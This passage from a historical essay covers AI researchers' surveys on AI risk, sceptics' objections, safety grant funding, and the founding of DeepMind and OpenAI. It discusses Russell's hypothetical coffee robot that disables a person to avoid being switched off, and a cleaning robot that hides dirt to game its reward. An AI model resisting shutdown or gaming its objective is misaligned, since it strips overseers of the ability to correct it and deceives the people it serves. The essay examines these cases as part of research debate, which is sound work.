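- 70% called it at least moderately important.

But 63% said working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer account by the group that ran the survey, described the results as broad support for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. A sceptic could equally say that most researchers accepted the problem but did not want to work on it yet.

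The researchers were more sceptical of the intelligence explosion. Half thought the argument for it was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be. Russell's version of the worry, which does not depend on an explosion, was therefore much more likely to persuade them than Good's.

Recollections of the period also suggest that researchers accepted the concern without treating it as urgent. One researcher who took up AI safety in those years recalled telling strangers at conferences that the work was meant to stop AI from killing everyone. They answered that it sounded cool, then talked about their own specialities. The same researcher recalled that Bengio moved fairly quickly from dismissing the subject to thinking that a few people should study it. Russell said that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously.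 Both Russell and the safety researcher were worried themselves, so they may have noticed support more readily than indifference, or been more hurt by indifference than a neutral observer would be.

Seventy-four of the researchers surveyed described a way that people misunderstand AI risk. The most common answer, from 13, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the present rate of progress. Eleven said that people wrongly expect AI to control them or come into conflict with them. Two thought that people underestimate the systemic risks to society.

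### Non-response, wording and spread

The 2016 respondents were not quite typical of the field. On average, they had 39% fewer citations than a sample of non-respondents and had worked in the field for 8.6 years, compared with 11.1. Grace and colleagues called these differences small. They probably had little effect on the forecasts, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines. Nobody can check in the same way whether people who found the subject silly were more likely to quit the survey after the first page.

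Wording made a much larger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and others estimated when machines could take over every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. Answers to the same question also differed depending on whether people had to give a year or a probability. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

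Estimates of the probability of extinction may be just as fragile. In a separate study, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. People who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, but, as AI Impacts conceded, some may have written 5% to mean "small".

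The respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. As Slate Star Codex pointed out, several were almost certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with one from North America expected it in 74. The single curve that newspapers reproduced also depended on choices about how to turn each person's three answers into a full forecast and how to combine those forecasts, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

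Most of the questions about danger came from people who already took it seriously. Bostrom co-wrote the first survey, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy supported the second. Both teams published their questions, so readers can judge whether the wording was fair. The invitation to the second survey was more neutral than Bostrom's, which named his forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its subtitle. The sceptics could have asked about danger too, but Etzioni asked only when superintelligence would arrive.

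### Why many researchers were not alarmed

Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reason for scepticism. In 2015 he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overpopulated one day, but nobody had landed there yet.

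The comparison implies that the danger is distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Muehlhauser had already answered the first point in his article for the World Economic Forum. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to begin early because the research and international coordination might take decades. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that AI researchers were active participants, like people planning to move the human race to Mars without having considered what anyone would breathe there.

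Ng's second claim is harder to dismiss. Legg, who was worried about superintelligent AI, had raised a similar doubt about abstract analysis in 2011. Muehlhauser himself conceded that the problem might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research.

Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, objected to the way people judged progress in AI. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay, he argued that when people see a machine do one thing well, they assume it has the general competence a person would need to do the same. A person who can describe a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and whether it is edible. A program of that time could produce the caption but not answer questions about either. Brooks also argued that people would live with many weaker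 machines and adjust to them before a superintelligence appeared, so it would not arrive suddenly in an otherwise unchanged world.

Dafoe and Russell answered confident predictions of slow progress with the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's "moonshine" remark. The example shows that an expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens, and at least as many AI experts have overestimated progress as underestimated it. It also doesn't affect Brooks's point about adjustment, which concerns how suddenly the machines would arrive, not how soon.

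LeCun also argued that machines have no survival instinct because they never evolved, an objection that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. When he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published this argument in 2019, Russell replied in an online discussion with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. Its expected score is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it can disable the person first. It will therefore disable the person even when *p* is tiny, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

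LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that engineers could add new terms to the objective whenever they noticed bad behaviour. For example, if the designer subtracts 0.05 for disabling a person, the robot will do it only when *p* is above 5%, and a large enough penalty will stop it altogether. Russell was right that a machine can resist being switched off without a survival instinct, but a designer who foresees the problem can often prevent it, as LeCun argued. They disagreed about whether designers would foresee enough of these problems, and whether designers could still add a missing term once the machine had a reason to stop them.

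Other critics thought the alarm was itself harmful. Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that worry about a future existential threat distracted people from the harm AI was already doing to the poor and to minorities. One of her examples was software that courts used to predict reoffending, which had wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. The same complaint later divided people working on AI ethics from those working on AI safety.

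Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers who worked on long-term risk, replied in 2019 that the two sets of concerns overlapped and that work on one often helped with the other. For example, a method that shows why a system reached its decision is useful both to a defendant and to someone worried about misalignment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in experiments on more than 10,000 people, reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it offers little evidence about where journalists, governments and donors direct their attention and money, which was probably Crawford's other concern.

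### Zuckerberg and Musk

The entrepreneurs were divided too. In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and that they should regulate it before it was too late. Just over a week later, during a live broadcast, someone asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's view. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to save lives by diagnosing diseases and making cars safer. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited".

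Neither man offered much of an argument in this exchange. Zuckerberg listed AI's benefits, which a person can accept while still fearing a catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell had made that point against Etzioni, noting that engineers can study nuclear meltdowns without forgetting the value of cheap electricity. Musk claimed to know more than Zuckerberg but did not say what Zuckerberg had misunderstood.

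LeCun ran Zuckerberg's AI laboratory, and Musk had read Bostrom and helped to start OpenAI. LeCun may well have contributed as much to Zuckerberg's confidence as Bostrom did to Musk's fear. If so, Musk and Zuckerberg's famous quarrel partly repeated one that academics were already having.

### What later surveys found

Researchers had not become more frightened by the end of the decade. A 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences received 524 replies to 2,652 invitations, and the median respondent gave only a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the survey's combined forecast, which was still a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060.

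AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 version went to authors who had published in six leading venues and drew 2,778 replies, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results of both surveys in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
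| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability of disaster stayed the same over seven years, though the expected date moved 14 years closer and support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points. The share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important or one of the most important in the field rose from 39% to 54%. Researchers may therefore have become more willing to act on the danger without thinking it more likely.

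The average in 2023 was 9%, higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or something as bad at 10% or more. Yet 55% said that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher can consistently believe that the danger is real and that most people who fear it do so for the wrong reasons.

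A response rate of 15% leaves room for doubt, but it is not unusual for a survey of this size. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace pointed to a rival survey that was 53% larger and had a response rate of 4%. Respondents in 2023 who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

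More recent panels include a wider range of experts, so they are poor evidence of a trend among AI researchers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those areas include discrimination and fraud as well as systems that pursue unintended goals, so the result doesn't show how many experts fear superintelligence.

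*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of another panel, made up of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In April and May 2026 the median expert on the panel saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI had to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

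This evidence shows little about whether academics and industry researchers feared superintelligence to different degrees. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities and 21% in industry, with some in both, but Grace and colleagues compared answers by region, seniority and citations, not by employer. In 2019, academics were more likely than others to respond. The closest comparison is between predicted dates for human-level AI. By 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were publicly predicting it between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the expert panel's median (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). However, these leaders are few, have a commercial interest in AI, and were not all using the same definition.

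### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

The sceptical forecasts have been most wrong about mathematics. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of this happening within ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

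The 2016 respondents expected machines to take even longer, about 43 years, to routinely prove publishable theorems of their own choosing. In 2025 the expert panel was divided over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

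In a later article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni listed signs that AGI might be approaching, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. According to the summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, the signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as working out what a pronoun refers to in a deliberately ambiguous sentence. Language models have since mastered that task, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

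The record is more mixed for machines that have to handle objects. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant could within about six years, but the 2023 respondents still placed this in the future. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those of 2016, and researchers now expected 15 of them later than before. Brooks, a roboticist, had reason to warn against judging a machine's general competence by one impressive performance.

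Ng's Mars comparison has aged worst, because it assumed that superintelligent AI was far off. LeCun's argument is about what machines will want, not when they will arrive, so progress in mathematics does not affect it.

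## Grant records: how donors' money built a research field

In the 2016 survey, most machine-learning researchers accepted that Russell's problem was real but thought other work was more valuable. Before 2015, very few organisations paid people to study the problem full time, and those that did relied heavily on money from technology entrepreneurs.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the first institutes

In February 2006 Thiel offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 to match other people's gifts, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*. His foundation's gifts eventually came to $1,627,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* lists almost the same total for Tallinn, $1,631,447 by April 2026, including matching money his gifts attracted. An older copy of the list shows $1,085,447 for him, so about a third of his total probably arrived after the 2010s.

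Thiel and Tallinn gave similar amounts for different reasons. Tallinn feared an AI disaster, while Thiel had been more worried about delay. Historians can infer from a gift that the donor wanted an organisation to exist, but they need other evidence to learn why.

The institutes were small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts MIRI's 2014 revenue at about $1.24 million and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget at about $1 million. It has no figure for CSER, which Tallinn founded with Price and Rees in 2012.

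Tallinn also paid for the San Juan conference "single handedly", according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute spent $2.9 million that year, about 5% of it on conferences, mostly San Juan, so the meeting probably cost no more than about $145,000. Musk promised about $10 million, roughly 70 times that amount, ten days after the conference ended.

### How the 2015 grant round worked

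Musk's $10 million was more than four times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. CSER, which Musk advised, announced the gift on 15 January (CSER 2015). The Future of Life Institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants, open to universities and non-profits in any country.

The Future of Life Institute was more open about the danger with grant applicants than it had been with signatories. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) repeated the warning from Hawking and Russell's newspaper article that creating advanced AI might be the last event in human history. It promised priority to research that would keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Research on a present-day problem could also qualify if solving it looked like a first step towards that goal.

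Nearly 300 applicants for project grants each sent a summary of 300 to 500 words and a rough budget by 1 March. They asked for $105 million in total. A panel invited the most promising to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and the panel chose the winners in late June. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, about one applicant in eight.

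Open Philanthropy followed the round from the start, and Amodei, one of its advisers, joined the review panel. Its staff concluded that there were more good proposals than the available money could fund, so they added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the institute had to spend Musk's money at exactly $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects could use only the first year's money, so funding them risked leaving some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution helped pay for shorter projects, and its staff persuaded several applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

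The institute announced awards of about $7 million, or $189,000 per team. The awards listed in its annual report total slightly less, $6,704,830, an average of $181,000. A single award of $1.5 million to Bostrom raised the average. The median grant was $125,000, often for three years' work.

These were small budgets for university research. The institute had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading universities withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that they withdrew partly because the budgets were small, and that their withdrawal helped explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning.

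### What the money paid for

The table classifies the 37 awards by their titles and summaries and compares the result with the split the institute had planned. Some awards could go in either of two rows, such as a project to build moral judgement into software, which is listed as technical.

| Kind of work | Planned share | Grants | Amount awarded | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | About 50% | 25 | $4.03 million | 60% |
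| Policy, strategy, law, ethics and economics | About 35% | 8 | $2.22 million | 33% |
| Education and meetings | About 15% | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Much of the technical work would have looked normal in any computer science department. Dietterich received $200,000 to study how a system can notice when it meets something its designers did not anticipate. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received the same amount to study how trading algorithms might destabilise financial markets. Russell won the largest project grant, $342,727, to develop systems that learn what people want by watching them. Such systems have to allow for human limitations because, as his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* points out, people's failure to cure cancer does not mean that they don't care about it.

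Ten projects, which received 19% of the money, dealt directly with AI that matches or surpasses people. They included Russell's project and MIRI's $250,000 project on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests. Bostrom's $1.5 million was for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, which he said would focus on AI that exceeds human abilities "in most domains of interest", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Including the centre raises the share to 41%, and two more projects on learning human values could reasonably be added, for a total of 45%. Most of the money therefore went to problems that researchers could study without fearing superintelligence.

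The summaries are an unreliable guide to what the winners believed, because applicants knew what the institute wanted to fund. Selman received $24,950 to work out whether machines could go far beyond human intelligence, and how quickly, using the mathematics of how hard problems are for computers. In his technical abstract, he wrote that researchers expected human-level AI "on a range of cognitive tasks" within one or two decades. He had also given Popular Science that limit, but he left it out of his summary for the public.

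Open Philanthropy raised a similar problem two years later in its review of the round, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Its staff had become more concerned about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. They thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others were promising. Eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community (the movement to do the most good) who would probably have pursued similar work without the grants.

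By then the grant winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Public money may also have followed. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like the institute's in a call for proposals. The reviewers did not know whether the grants themselves had contributed to this.

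### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first came across the argument in 2007 and for years declined to fund work on it. He thought the topic fascinating and under-studied, but the people with relevant expertise did not endorse MIRI's views. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled assuming that specialists had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. He guessed that they shared the objection he had raised with Tallinn in 2011, that a powerful AI could give advice, as Google Maps does, without acting on it.

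Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's book appeared, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell publicly agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of those from AI researchers used his objection about Google Maps. Reports from San Juan persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not treat the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was too broad.

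How much Karnofsky should have changed his mind depends on how hard the critics had looked. If someone starts with a 50% belief that a strong rebuttal exists, and a famous book would have an 80% chance of drawing it out if it existed, that belief should fall to about 17% when none appears. If the chance of drawing it out is only 30%, because most specialists never read the book, the belief should fall only to about 41%. Karnofsky himself observed that researchers had given the subject little thought, which makes the smaller change more reasonable. His other reasons included progress in deep learning and his growing respect for the effective altruism community.

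Karnofsky's account supports the view that academics brought in donors, at least in part. GiveWell's notes record Russell's worries about badly specified goals in February 2014, nearly a year before Musk's gift, so grants from this round cannot have produced them. But Karnofsky had already heard the argument from Yudkowsky's circle, and Russell and the other academics mainly removed his reason for doubting it. He came to rely less on conventional experts, concluding that no existing field had the relevant expertise and that it was not clear anyone had thought about the matter more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

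Musk also said that academics had influenced him, pointing to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" when he announced his gift. He had given his own warning three months earlier, so their agreement may explain the timing of his gift but not his concern about AI.

The meeting that helped persuade both Musk and Karnofsky had depended on money from Tallinn, an entrepreneur. The agreement reached by the academics who met there encouraged larger donors, who then paid other academics to do research. Entrepreneurs and academics influenced each other, and the records do not show that either group simply recruited the other.

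### Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

Open Philanthropy's grants were also largely technology money. The money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, but Open Philanthropy's staff decided where to send it. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that these risks would be a major priority that year. He saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, but serious enough to justify the work.

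To test this judgement, Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, looking especially for sceptics, and 25 agreed. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers who had an opinion were broadly supportive. But a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical had declined, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the question. Some may have been polite because a possible funder was asking. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber".

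In August 2016 Open Philanthropy granted the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell. This was 16 times the grant Russell had received the year before, and about four-fifths of the combined value of all 37 awards in the previous year's round. Russell already had tenure and a public position on the danger, so the money probably did not change his mind. But it let him hire researchers and train doctoral students who might otherwise have chosen another subject.

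The grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was much larger, at $30 million over three years, and more controversial. OpenAI was trying to build AGI, and Karnofsky joined its board as part of the arrangement. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes critics' argument that the grant helped OpenAI to succeed and so accelerated a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, the grant did little to speed it up, but Open Philanthropy would also have had little influence by threatening to withhold further funds. The defence therefore depends mostly on what Karnofsky could achieve on the board.

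Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties with OpenAI. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela, and lived in the same house as Amodei and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also disclosed ties in 2015. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and Daniel Dewey, who helped run the Future of Life Institute's round, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to support it. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy to oversee its work on AI risk.

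These disclosures show that funders and recipients belonged to a small social circle, which some critics say captured the field. They do not show that any grant was a favour. The panel of AI experts offered some protection against favouritism in 2015, funding only four of the ten proposals that advanced to the second stage with Amodei's support. The OpenAI grant went through no comparable competition, so readers have to rely more on Open Philanthropy's judgement.

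### Turning the worry into ordinary research problems

Machine-learning researchers needed specific problems to work on as well as money, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did much to provide them. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Christiano of Berkeley. Three of the six had links to the 2015 grant round. Amodei had reviewed proposals, Christiano had won $50,000 for research on human oversight, and Steinhardt had won $88,050 for a summer programme.

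"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of AI systems. It said that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Much of the paper uses an office cleaning robot as its example.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
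|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it cannot ask its owner about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

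Researchers can study each of these with a small system and measure the result. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second it takes to cross a room. The route through the vase takes 10 seconds and the route around it takes 14, so the robot breaks the vase. If breaking the vase loses it another five points, the direct route loses 15 points in total, so the robot goes around. But the designer cannot list every object that someone might not want broken.

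A more general solution is to penalise any change from the room's starting state, but this gives the robot a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. Amodei and his co-authors suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. People would have moved their chairs anyway, so the robot isn't penalised for that, but it is still penalised for breaking the vase. Researchers can test this in a simulated room, find where it fails and publish an improvement.

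The older arguments are still recognisable in these examples. The vase is something the objective leaves out, as in Russell's argument, and the robot that hides dirt from itself resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which raises its own count of wins. Readers only had to accept that present methods could produce such faults, which researchers could already see in small systems.

Campos and Schiff call the paper seminal. They count it as part of OpenAI's empirical research, which they credit with helping to bring AI safety into mainstream academia. This is plausible because the problems suited the experiments and conferences that machine-learning researchers already had. However, the paper's popularity is poor evidence that these researchers had come to fear superintelligence, since someone could spend a career on distributional shift for other reasons, such as helping self-driving cars cope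 with snow.

### Who depended on the money

A grant could matter far more to one recipient than to another. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute for AI Impacts, the small forecasting group that later ran the surveys of AI researchers. Together the grants would support one part-time researcher until September 2016. Dietterich, a professor and president of AAAI, would have kept his job without his $200,000 grant.

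The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depended on donors throughout. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve that have given at least $500,000 each, none of them a university or a government. Most of the named individuals made their money or reputation in software or cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $15.9 million by April 2026, nearly ten times as much as Thiel's foundation. Across the whole field, Open Philanthropy's grants had reached $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. A funder that large can decide which questions people study full time without asking anyone to change their opinions.

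Grant records are good evidence of when money arrived, what donors prioritized and who would have struggled without it. They cannot show whether donors bought a recipient's agreement, because a donor who pays people to agree and a donor who looks for people who already agree leave the same records. Dates help in some cases. MIRI's staff and Russell held their views before these large grants, so donors more likely selected them for those views than changed their minds. It is much harder to tell for a student who entered the field after 2016, when a researcher worried about AI had better prospects of a salary than before.

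At least one grant recipient publicly disagreed with the Future of Life Institute. Weld won $200,000 in 2015 to teach planning software to avoid harmful side effects, and two years later the institute published his objection to one of its Asilomar principles.

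## Company emails and court testimony: the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Thiel, Tallinn and Musk were among the entrepreneurs who funded early work on AI safety, and they also funded attempts to build AGI. All three invested in DeepMind, and Musk later helped start OpenAI. Leaks and a lawsuit have since revealed some of what the founders of both companies said in private, where they had less need to alarm or reassure the public.

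### DeepMind and its first investors

DeepMind sought money from people who already took superintelligence seriously. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk on building AGI at the Singularity Summit, which Thiel funded. Hodson's 2019 investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and that his real aim was one minute with Thiel. DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel.

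DeepMind could appeal to Thiel, who worried about delay, because it intended to build AGI, and to Tallinn, who worried about disaster, because at least one founder, Legg, considered AI the greatest risk of the century. The early investors made about 50 times what they had put in when Google bought the company, so their investments alone are poor evidence of what they feared.

Hassabis raised the danger with Musk himself. They met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis later visited Musk's rocket factory. According to *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, Musk explained in the canteen that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk became an early investor in DeepMind, as Pastis (2023) notes in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial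 intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*

Well before he recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, Musk had therefore probably heard the worry from someone who was building AGI. Hassabis told this story from memory about a decade later, but it suggests that Bostrom had less to do with starting Musk's concern than Musk's public statements imply.

By 2016 Hassabis was trying to calm people down. A blog post (pbokelly, 2016) quotes a magazine profile in which he noted with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped warning of extinction since they met. Musk had received an "anti-pep talk" too. Hassabis may have thought that public alarm would hurt DeepMind, or that the danger was real but too distant to deserve headlines. His talk with Musk in the canteen makes it hard to believe that he thought the danger was imaginary.

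### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $500 million to $600 million, depending on the report. In *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, Popular Science reported an odd condition, that Google create an "ethics board" for the project, but had no idea what this meant. Neither company had announced the board, which became public through a leak. Later that year Hassabis was still setting it up, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

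In 2016 Hassabis described the members of DeepMind's ethics board only as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and said that the company would probably disclose their names "shortly". In January 2017 The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

A safety board of some kind met at least once. *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, describes a gathering at SpaceX attended by Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. According to a passage quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis was angry that both guests had learned of DeepMind's plans there and exploited that knowledge "to double-cross him" by backing OpenAI.

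Hodson found evidence that the founders had secured much more than an advisory committee. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

If these anonymous sources were right, the founders took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to have senior barristers write a contract about it, at a time when most AI researchers thought AGI was decades away. But the contract would also have let them keep their most valuable technology from Google, their new owner. It is therefore unclear from the contract whether they wanted to protect the world from a careless company or to keep their own company independent.

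The arrangement seems to have weakened. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had ended talks about giving DeepMind more independence. DeepMind's managers had suggested a partial spin-off or a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is not publicly known whether the 2014 agreement still had any force.

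Events at DeepMind's health division had already given some warning of this. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review its work and promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's products or services. One panel member resigned in 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent.

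### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, a few months after his essays on the danger of superhuman AI, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about 50 of the best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages.

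Altman probably meant what he had written in public, since people rarely ask whether they can stop a technology unless they see some reason to stop it. He had also asked governments for regulation, and he told Musk that the new project would "aggressively support" it. He could want regulation and still think AI unstoppable, because rules can make a project more careful without preventing it. But he also wanted help from Musk, who was very rich, and he may have chosen the argument about Google with that in mind.

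On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. He proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed to him the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people, whose financial rewards would not depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to cut corners.

Under Altman's plan, five people would govern the project: Musk, Gates, Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Altman himself. The technology was to serve "the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it was unclear.

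He also had a letter on regulation ready or in preparation, and suggested holding it back until the project was under way. He expected more people to support it then. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Around the same time, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were choosing the winners of Musk's safety grants.

The founders soon had to defend their promise to share their work. In January 2016 someone sent Musk the essay *Should AI Be Open?*, which included a parable about giving every household the instructions for an atomic device. Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment for the time being, and Musk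 answered the email with "Yup".

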